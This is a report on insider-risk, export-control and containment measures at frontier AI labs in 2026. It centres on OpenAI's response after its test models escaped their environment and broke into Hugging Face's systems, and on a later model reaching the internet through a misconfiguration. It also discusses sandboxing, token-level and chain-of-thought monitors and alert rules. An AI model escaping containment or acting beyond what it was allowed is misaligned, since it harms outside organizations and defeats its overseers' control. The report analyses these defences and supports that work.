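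xAI then allowed anyone who had requested a company computer to wait for it before installing the program. It also said that it would monitor only the websites and applications that tutors used during designated work hours. Hubstaff can track mouse movements and keystrokes as well, so tutors had to trust xAI to leave some of its functions unused. The change protected people who were willing to wait for a company laptop, but it did not end the monitoring.

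### Company laptops, private laptops and bans

No frontier lab appears to have published a full rule on how staff may use their own phones and laptops. The closest is Anthropic's requirement that only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems containing weights. The requirement doesn't cover whether a researcher may read work messages on a personal phone or take that phone into a meeting about an unreleased model.

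A company laptop gives the lab the most control with the least intrusion into the researcher's private life. Google could remotely lock Ding's laptop, collect it and use its activity logs to reconstruct his uploads. This would have been much harder with a computer he owned. However, the researcher has to wait for the laptop to arrive and carry a second machine when travelling.

Employees may object to monitoring even when the company owns the computer. RTÉ reports that Meta began recording keystrokes, mouse movements and periodic screenshots on its US employees' work laptops, with no way to opt out. Staff feared that the software would capture passwords, health information and details of their immigration status.

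For insider risk, a record of file transfers is probably more useful than a record of everything on the screen. A program that took a screenshot every ten minutes would produce 24,000 images in an eight-hour day across 500 employees, far more than a security team could look through. The images would also show unreleased work, so the lab would have to protect another large store of secrets. If the software's supplier stored the images, confidential material would leave the lab's network every day.

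Monitoring private laptops has all these problems, and the choice of hours adds another. Recording only during work hours, as xAI promised, protects employees' privacy in the evening but misses any files they copy then. Recording at all hours would cover that copying but also intrude on their private lives. Under either schedule, an employee could avoid being recorded by copying the files on another machine. Monitoring private laptops is cheap and quick to introduce, which may be why a company short of laptops would choose it, but it is a poor defence against anyone who plans a theft.

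A lab can instead ban private devices from sensitive work. If the ban covers only logging in, researchers need a company laptop but can otherwise work as before. Banning phones from certain rooms also prevents people from photographing a screen or recording a discussion, which software on the laptop would not detect. Researchers in those rooms would be harder to reach in a family emergency and could not use a phone to confirm a login.

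Honest employees would follow the ban, but someone prepared to hide a recorder would ignore it unless guards searched people at the door. A phone ban would not have covered the device at OpenAI, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no permission to be in the room. A lab might reasonably accept phone lockers, an entry log and frequent searches for a few rooms where leaders discuss secret projects. Extending those rules to every desk would burden hundreds of researchers to protect conversations that mostly happen elsewhere.

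## The June 2026 export directive and Anthropic's foreign staff

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, and it lasted 18 days. Before the rule, frontier labs had mostly decided for themselves which employees could use a model.

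### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration considered the problem serious and said Anthropic had not treated it that way.

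The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Freifeld of Reuters writes that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the concern.

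Anthropic switched off both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show citizenship. When another company builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic may not know who the users are.

This explains the shutdown for customers better than it explains the effect on staff. US employers must check each new employee's right to work, so Anthropic presumably knew, or could quickly find out, which of its employees were foreign nationals. The company did not say whether its American employees kept access to the models.

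On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5. Anthropic had been training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to fix the problem in Fable 5. Under the order, its foreign engineers could not have tested the fix on Fable 5 itself without a licence.

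Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in San Francisco, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

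Under the rule, "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents, so the term covers a British citizen on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. The order therefore probably affected fewer Anthropic employees than press reports about "non-citizen" staff implied.

A company needs a licence only if it releases something to a person, the rules control it for that person's country, and no exception applies. Lutnick imposed the control through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters for sales of chip technology to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

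Letting a person only send prompts to a model is probably not a release of technology to that person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.

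Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving someone the program as a deemed export. This comparison to ordinary software is persuasive, though no court had ruled on it when the essay appeared. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

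### Weights, unreleased models and weapons evaluations

The government has a stronger case when a researcher handles the weights. The weights are the technology itself, so access to them is probably a release, according to Harvard Law Review. Whether the lab needs a licence then depends on whether the weights are controlled. A January 2025 rule would have controlled some weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and it does not enforce it. Lutnick's order applied only to the two models it named. If Commerce sent another letter covering a new model, a lab could suddenly need a licence for a foreign researcher who had been working freely on that model's weights.

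A lab could enforce a nationality rule on weights fairly easily, since researchers already have to request access. Internal tools are harder to control because they often send requests to a model automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee who uses a controlled model through such a tool may also receive a deemed export. For example, a researcher might use Fable 5 to grade another model's answers. If the researcher lost access halfway through and switched to an older grader, the scores before and after the switch would be hard to compare.

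Unreleased models create a further problem, because they are typically more capable and less restricted than public versions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's output can be controlled technology even if the model is not. It recommends that labs log employees' prompts and the model's outputs. A record of opened files, which is enough in other industries, would miss information the model produces on request.

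The risk is highest in weapons-related evaluations, where researchers try to obtain dangerous information from the model. The lab can't know beforehand what the model will produce or which law will cover it. Commerce's rules cover some technology, but military technology falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude some employees from certain evaluations, though not from models generally.

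A lab could limit the loss by dividing the work. A Chinese chemist might help design an evaluation and see the pass rate, while a colleague reads the transcripts. But the transcripts show where the model went wrong, and the chemist may be the most likely to notice that a dangerous-looking answer would not work.

### The effect on Anthropic's staff

Public reports describe confusion more than lost research. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models and that management's explanation changed several times. Some employees first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. One employee asked in an internal message, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

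The messages and discussions in that account concerned customers, the reason for the order and the company's planned stock-market listing, and included no example of a stopped experiment. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so foreign staff could continue work that didn't depend on the new ones, but researchers studying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had no real substitute.

Resolving the dispute also took up researchers' time. Freifeld reports that Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day. When the controls ended, the company promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, set up teams for shared government priorities, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation and may help Anthropic's own safety work. But the staff and chips committed to it are unavailable for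 other projects, and the company did not say how many of either it had committed.

### Sorting researchers by nationality

The order worried other labs because officials had considered a broader restriction before. According to Just Security, which cites The Information, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president signed on June 2. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully with the government. He said staying ahead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere in the world.

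OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but the industry does depend heavily on foreign recruits. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates how many people a nationality rule would exclude, since it includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. Labs do not publish how many foreign persons they employ.

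A nationality rule is easy to apply, since a lab can check a passport in minutes but may never learn whom an employee talks to outside work. Nationality can also matter for security because foreign governments can put pressure on their citizens' relatives at home. A May 2026 opinion article in Splice Today complained that frontier AI work had no equivalent of a security clearance and argued that a Chinese lab would never give an American engineer similar access. The lack of clearances is a good reason to check people in sensitive jobs, but it doesn't show that citizenship is the right test. China's secrecy is a weaker argument, because the United States would lose more by turning foreign researchers away.

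A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are foreign persons. Thirty researchers can move weights or run weapons evaluations. If nationality makes no difference to who gets those jobs, nine of the 30 are foreign persons. A ban on foreign staff would cut off all 300, including 291 who have no such access, and would do nothing about the 21 Americans and permanent residents who do. Checking everyone in the sensitive jobs would involve only 30 people.

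### Vetting by level of access

Just Security proposes that labs adopt technology control plans, which companies in other industries use to specify who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The checks on an employee would depend on how much harm their access could cause.

| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
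| Using unreleased models, or running weapons or cyber evaluations | Travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and finances, and continuous checks |

The proposal mainly concerns foreign employees, though a lab could apply the same checks to Americans in the same jobs. Even then, the checks would affect some people more than others. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would have to explain her travel and contacts there, whatever her citizenship. Unlike a ban, a review would at least let her explain them. Questionnaires also depend on honest answers, and Linwei Ding did not answer Google's investigator honestly.

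Nationality would still matter when a job required a licence. Existing exceptions let labs share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person, and the lab must keep that employee away from the controlled work while the government decides. A French researcher might therefore be able to start work immediately, while a Chinese researcher who passed the same review would have to wait for a licence.

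California law complicates the more detailed checks. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate.

Government help could avoid that problem. About a week before the Anthropic order, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form the partnerships could take, but did not specify whom agencies would vet or how. Just Security suggests that agencies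 keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher who lost access because of a mistake might never learn what to correct.

### Later rules

When Lutnick eased the order on June 26, he reserved the right to change its scope again. Four members of Congress had already asked him, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers.

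In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the June 2 executive order as the current framework, a voluntary process in which companies show the government their models before release. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. He also said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

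Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control that sets technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. A lab could then tell during development whether a model was likely to need licences, and apply for them before its foreign researchers lost access.

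## OpenAI's research clusters after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI halted many research workloads and spent the following weeks deciding which could run again. Unlike the export order that had restricted Anthropic's foreign staff a month earlier, these restrictions came from the company's own management and applied to researchers of any nationality.

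Nearly everything known about those weeks comes from OpenAI's own posts and a press briefing on August 18. The coverage quotes executives but none of the researchers whose work stopped.

### From a general halt to individual reviews

OpenAI's first restriction applied to inference, which means running a trained model to get its output. The company wrote on August 18 that it had immediately stopped frontier-model inference on its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The halt therefore covered much more than training. A researcher could presumably still ask a frontier model to summarize a document, which needs no tools, but most research on AI agents would have had to stop because agents work by running code and using tools.

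OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", though it gave no date. It then went through the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that some workloads were "slowly resuming".

Two jobs that use the same model can need very different connections, so a single rule for all workloads would have either let risky jobs through or kept harmless ones stopped. Individual reviews are slower than applying a single rule, and teams have to wait their turn. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, but if 300 workloads needed review and the reviewers cleared ten each working day, the last team would wait six weeks and the average team about three.

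OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. TechSpot notes that the company never said when the slowdown started or when it expected to return to a normal pace.

The largest planned RL run was on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the date it restarted, 39 days after the company's first containment measures on July 20. The delay may have been shorter than 39 days, because it is unclear whether the run had begun before the incident. OpenAI called it a "planned" run in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run. If OpenAI had meant to start it on August 10, for example, the delay was 18 days.

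OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest run. Small runs are easier to watch, but moving any run to a secure environment takes engineers' time, and a company will usually spend that time on its most important run first. A researcher with a small, speculative project could therefore wait longer than the team training the next flagship model.

### Astra and the second reason for stopping

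Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On August 7 the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the model's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

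Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that threshold, and that this was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* describes a shift from using such thresholds mainly to decide on release to applying stronger safeguards during development. This means a test result can now restrict the experiments researchers run on a model, even if its release is months away.

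OpenAI's executives gave inconsistent accounts of how the two reasons were connected. Forlini reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety research, said at a briefing the same day that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a similar incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, which cites CNN.

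OpenAI stopped tool-using models on its clusters immediately after the incident, more than two weeks before its finding about Astra, so the incident probably caused the general halt. The finding better explains why Astra workloads faced stricter rules and stayed paused longer. OpenAI has cited both the incident and the finding as reasons for the RL pause.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's researchers had already lost time that spring, when the company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month.

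### Isolation, privileges and shared services

Some of the restrictions became permanent. OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any workload that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. The rule also covers software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that checks the totals in spreadsheets produced by a model needs a sandbox even if the model runs no code, because a malformed file could exploit a flaw in the program.

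OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) specifies virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Separate network controls surround the sandbox and the cluster, so a failure in one set should not expose everything else.

Virtual machines usually start more slowly than lighter sandboxes, but this probably delays researchers only slightly. A training run that makes 2 million attempts, 5,000 at a time, would take about 20 minutes longer if each attempt started three seconds later. Moving a job into the new sandbox is likely to take far more time. The researcher has to get the model's tools and scoring programs working there, then check that the scores have not shifted, because a change in the test environment alone could make a model appear to have improved.

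OpenAI also narrowed outbound access, although SiliconANGLE had reported in 2025 that the company already denied such access by default. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, but they can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages if a specific workflow needs them. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may use the service or fetch live pages through it.

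Stored pages are good enough for a model that needs to look up a programming language's documentation, but they are much less useful for studying how an agent fills in forms or reacts when a website changes, because they don't respond. These were the rules in August, before OpenAI paused training in late September, its second pause in three months according to the Russian news site The Insider.

Many jobs on a cluster use shared services, such as an internal store of software packages. These services save researchers work, but an attacker or a model could use one to reach many jobs. OpenAI has also removed some of these services that might be vulnerable, and is isolating, restricting or replacing those that high-risk jobs can still reach.

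Without the service, each team may have to package its own software. If 200 teams each spent two days on this, OpenAI would lose 400 working days. Some copies of the software might also get a fix late or never, as with separate code repositories. A hardened replacement would avoid most of this work, but researchers would have to wait for engineers to build it.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges. It had already put time limits on researchers' access to sensitive resources in 2024, so the latest reductions may partly affect the accounts that automated jobs use. If so, a withdrawn permission, like an expired one, can stop a job while nobody is watching, and the researcher then has to work out which permission it lost.

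OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research prototype involved in the incident and restricted it from research access. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so the shutdown did not affect customers. Researchers who had used it as a baseline could no longer repeat their tests on it. Anyone who wanted to study why it behaved as it did would need special access or saved transcripts.

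### What monitoring costs

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor every job that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools, including everyday use by staff.

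Small detectors first examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model did, the reasoning it wrote down and the order of events. Most activity should need only the first check, so the total computing power required depends on how often the detectors find something suspicious.

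OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, with substantial variation between workloads. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this a "substantial compute tax". The estimate covers only monitored inference, so it does not mean that the cost of all research has risen by 20 percent.

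An evaluation consists almost entirely of inference, so a team with enough compute for 120 evaluations can run about 100 with monitoring. In training, only some of the chips generate the model's attempts, while others use the scores to adjust the model. If a run needs 10,000 chips and 6,000 of them generate attempts, monitoring requires another 1,200 chips, or 12 percent more for the whole run. A job that uses no tools may need no extra compute.

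Monitoring researchers' own AI assistants could add to the cost. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If monitoring these agents costs the same 20 percent, it would add about $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for one at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower than its customer prices.

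It is uncertain how much OpenAI benefits from this expense. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But it also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognize the behaviour involved. A detector should do well on a case its designers studied, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

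Forlini also questions the monitors because they rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. That may also limit researchers, who might have to give up a training method that improved results but made the reasoning less trustworthy.

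### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

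The rule makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. Without it, a tired engineer might let an expensive run continue. SecurityWeek describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI calls it "expected", which may leave responders some discretion. OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page soon enough.

A false alarm can waste a lot of computing time. If it stops a training run on 5,000 chips for three hours and the chips sit idle, 15,000 chip-hours are lost. The run also loses any work done since it last saved its progress. If it saves every two hours, that is an hour of work on average, or another 5,000 chip-hours. An interrupted evaluation uses fewer chips but can be awkward to resume, because the researcher has to make sure that the second half runs under the same conditions as the first.

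Frequent alarms would also wear people out. If OpenAI monitored 500 runs a day and one in 100 set off a false alarm serious enough to need a response, responders would be paged about every five hours, day and night. The researcher who designed an experiment is the person most likely to recognise its behaviour as harmless, so researchers may have to be on call for their own runs. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it gets, how many are false or how many runs it has stopped.

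Even so, the rule is probably worth some wasted computing time. A wrongly stopped run loses hours, while the July incident disrupted frontier research for weeks. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The case for the rule would be weaker if most alarms were false, since responders, like the people who approve access requests, could stop paying attention.

### Which work moved first

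OpenAI could not move every workload to its new environments at once, so it disrupted some work more than the rest. The table shows the rules as of August.

| Work | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring, and stronger isolation for untrusted code | Some resumed after individual review |
| Astra | The strictest security, and monitoring whenever it uses tools | Some continued, but many workloads were still paused on August 18 |
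| Cyber-related research | The strictest security, whichever model it uses | Many workloads were still paused on August 18 |
| Safety and alignment research | The rules for the model and tools involved | OpenAI moved it to the new environments first |
| The largest RL run | New safety and security requirements for its training environment | Restarted on August 28 |

It made sense for OpenAI to put safety and alignment research first. Alignment research aims to make models behave as intended, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of good behaviour before it restarted its largest run. Holding back the alignment experiments would have delayed that evidence, and with it the restart of the other work.

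The priority given to safety research conflicts with the strict rules on cyber work. OpenAI measures how dangerous a model is partly by asking it to carry out difficult cyber tasks, so a cyber evaluation is both safety research and one of the riskiest jobs on the cluster. It should therefore move early but also meet the highest standard. Some of these evaluations must have continued or resumed quickly, because OpenAI ran more tests on Astra in August and had confirmed by September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold.

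The order also gives researchers an incentive to call their work safety research. A project that makes a model better at admitting mistakes could reasonably count as alignment research or as an ordinary product improvement, and OpenAI has not published criteria for deciding which. Researchers whose work had no plausible safety purpose, such as those studying how to train agents more efficiently, presumably had to wait behind both groups.

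OpenAI says that it also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That fraction comes from one unnamed person. The reassignment came two months before the arrest over the hidden recorder, so it was not a response to that case.

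The reassignment probably shortened the wait for researchers, since a workload could not move until somebody had built a secure environment for it. But production engineers normally maintain and improve a company's systems, so a quarter of that work had to wait or pass to colleagues. Engineers new to the research cluster also need time to learn how it works, and the people who could best teach them were already busy with the migration.

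### How much research OpenAI lost

OpenAI has not quantified the "great cost and delays" that its new standards brought to frontier research. In early August, experts told Fortune that the company had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. Forlini repeats this estimate but notes that the total is unknown. The estimate excludes the engineers' time, the new environments and the delayed research.

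Idle chips alone could have cost OpenAI more than the investigation. If the two-week RL pause had left 20,000 chips unused, and each was worth $3 an hour, the company would have lost about $20 million. The chip count and price are assumptions, and a lab short of computing power would try hard to give the chips to other projects. If OpenAI had reassigned them, the main loss would have been the delay to the paused research, and researchers in other areas might have gained computing time.

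Research continued, according to OpenAI's own figures. Fortune reports that experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* similarly describes a pause in a specific part of high-risk training and testing, while most research and product work continued.

This record doesn't disprove the claim of delay. A count of experiments can give a ten-minute test the same weight as a month-long training run. Researchers who cannot use a frontier model with tools may run many small experiments on weaker models, and coding agents make it easy to start more of them. The two-week pause may also have ended by then. The count is good evidence against a general standstill, but it is limited evidence about the most advanced research, where OpenAI claims to have lost time.

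Glaese, an OpenAI executive, said on August 18, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads had still not met the tougher standard.

OpenAI has reasons to describe how much stopping workloads set back its research differently to different people. A large setback makes it look responsible to regulators, while a small one reassures investors before its planned stock-market listing. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the setback by publishing how many workloads it stopped, the median time before they resumed, and the share that never resumed. These figures would not reveal how its models work.

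### Who decided, and who could object

OpenAI's posts use "we" when describing its decisions and do not name the people who reviewed the workloads. They also do not specify whether a security engineer acting alone could stop a project, whether a research leader could overrule that engineer, or how long a review should take.

More is known about the people above the reviewers. OpenAI's technical report names the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, which assesses models and safeguards and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board independently oversees safety and security. Both helped review the company's response to the incident, but neither seems likely to have examined hundreds of individual jobs.

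OpenAI plans to set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its incident-response plan will also specify who can isolate systems and who can restore them. These plans suggest that responsibility was unclear for at least part of the summer, though OpenAI may have had informal arrangements that worked. Clearer rules should also help researchers, who would know whom to ask when they want to restart a run.

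OpenAI was reorganizing its safety staff at the same time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reports that at the end of July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* objects that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now decide whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and that OpenAI has not named them.

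That decision is different from approving a workload, but it affects researchers because a finding of Critical triggers the strictest rules. People responsible for a product may be reluctant to make a finding that delays it. In August they, or whoever had the authority then, did restrict Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent a difficult decision in its first test.

OpenAI's published plans describe no way for a researcher to appeal when a workload fails its review. The closest thing is case-by-case access to the cached internet service, but this is a way to grant exceptions to a rule, not to reconsider a refusal. OpenAI does not say who grants this access or on what grounds. A researcher whose workload failed its review could change it and try again, as some evidently did. This works if the problem is a weak sandbox that an engineer can replace, but not if the researcher thinks the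 reviewer misunderstood the experiment, or if the experiment needs the connection that the reviewer refused.

Appeals would have taken time from the security engineers who were trying to clear the queue, which is a fair reason not to offer them in the first weeks of an emergency. That reason is weaker for permanent rules. A second reviewer with a deadline of a few days could correct mistakes while refused jobs stayed blocked, and OpenAI could use a record of the appeals to see which controls most often stopped harmless research.

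## OpenAI's training without live internet access

In August 2026 OpenAI still let some research jobs fetch live web pages if it approved the connection. Many outsiders thought it should disconnect its models completely. By October it had done so for all training of its frontier models, apparently without moving its researchers into the data centres.

### The argument over disconnection

On July 30, soon after that month's incident, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security specialists thought labs may need to test frontier models in a fully cordoned-off environment. The specialists doubted that ordinary network restrictions could still contain the models with the strongest hacking skills. Their argument was about testing and did not settle whether labs should also disconnect everyday training from the internet.

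UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes how an OpenAI security engineer answered commenters on X in September. Almost every post had drawn five to ten comments complaining about the sandbox or asking why OpenAI could not just unplug the model. The engineer, who posts anonymously but whose role OpenAI had earlier confirmed, replied that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that the engineer still considered the problem tractable.

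This is mainly an argument about how hard it is to keep models disconnected from the internet. If 2,000 researchers each change an environment once a week, and one change in 10,000 accidentally opens a path to the internet, the lab would get a new opening about every five weeks, even if its policy forbade all of them. The lab could review every change first, but 2,000 reviews a week would delay many experiments. Otherwise, it has to put the barrier where researchers' changes can't affect it.

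Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the more drastic measure of separating AI data centres from the internet. He told Fortune in October that this would in effect require research teams to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. A team with experiments in two states would have to split up or travel, and anyone who wanted to check a run at night would have to go back to the building.

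Adler's point about acting alone is stronger for theft, where it resembles Google DeepMind's argument about SL4, than for rogue models. An OpenAI model that stays offline can't break into another company's systems, so outsiders stand to gain even if no other lab does the same. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents.

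OpenAI would still bear the burden of isolating its training, but according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), Anthropic had started to limit its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

### The September pause

On September 20, a frontier model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and restarted them on October 1. It explained the new arrangements on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

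Two reports, IANS's *Rogue AI threat* and UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, date the event to September 2, probably because of a dropped digit. OpenAI's own statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives September 20. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reports an 11-day pause, which fits only the later date. Counting from September 2 would make the pause 29 days.

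According to OpenAI's statement, the company had removed live internet access and built an offline substitute for the web before the model found a way out of that substitute. Business Standard likewise says the environment was supposed to have no internet access. Some coverage instead presents offline training as OpenAI's response to the incident. The incident supports the security engineer's side of the argument, because OpenAI had forbidden the connection but left a way through by mistake.

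The pause apparently also kept researchers from using frontier models for some work other than training, since IANS reports that OpenAI resumed both RL training and internal inference on October 1. Researchers could presumably still use older models, but a team comparing two versions of an unreleased model would have had to wait.

Security testing was an apparent exception. Before restarting training, OpenAI used agents running on its most cyber-capable models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. Tests with weak models could hardly have shown whether the barriers would hold against strong ones. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's tests also exposed a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool, which has since been updated.

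During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, which argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of organized, evidence-backed argument about risk that other safety-critical industries require. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now, because a new model can behave in ways its developers did not expect.

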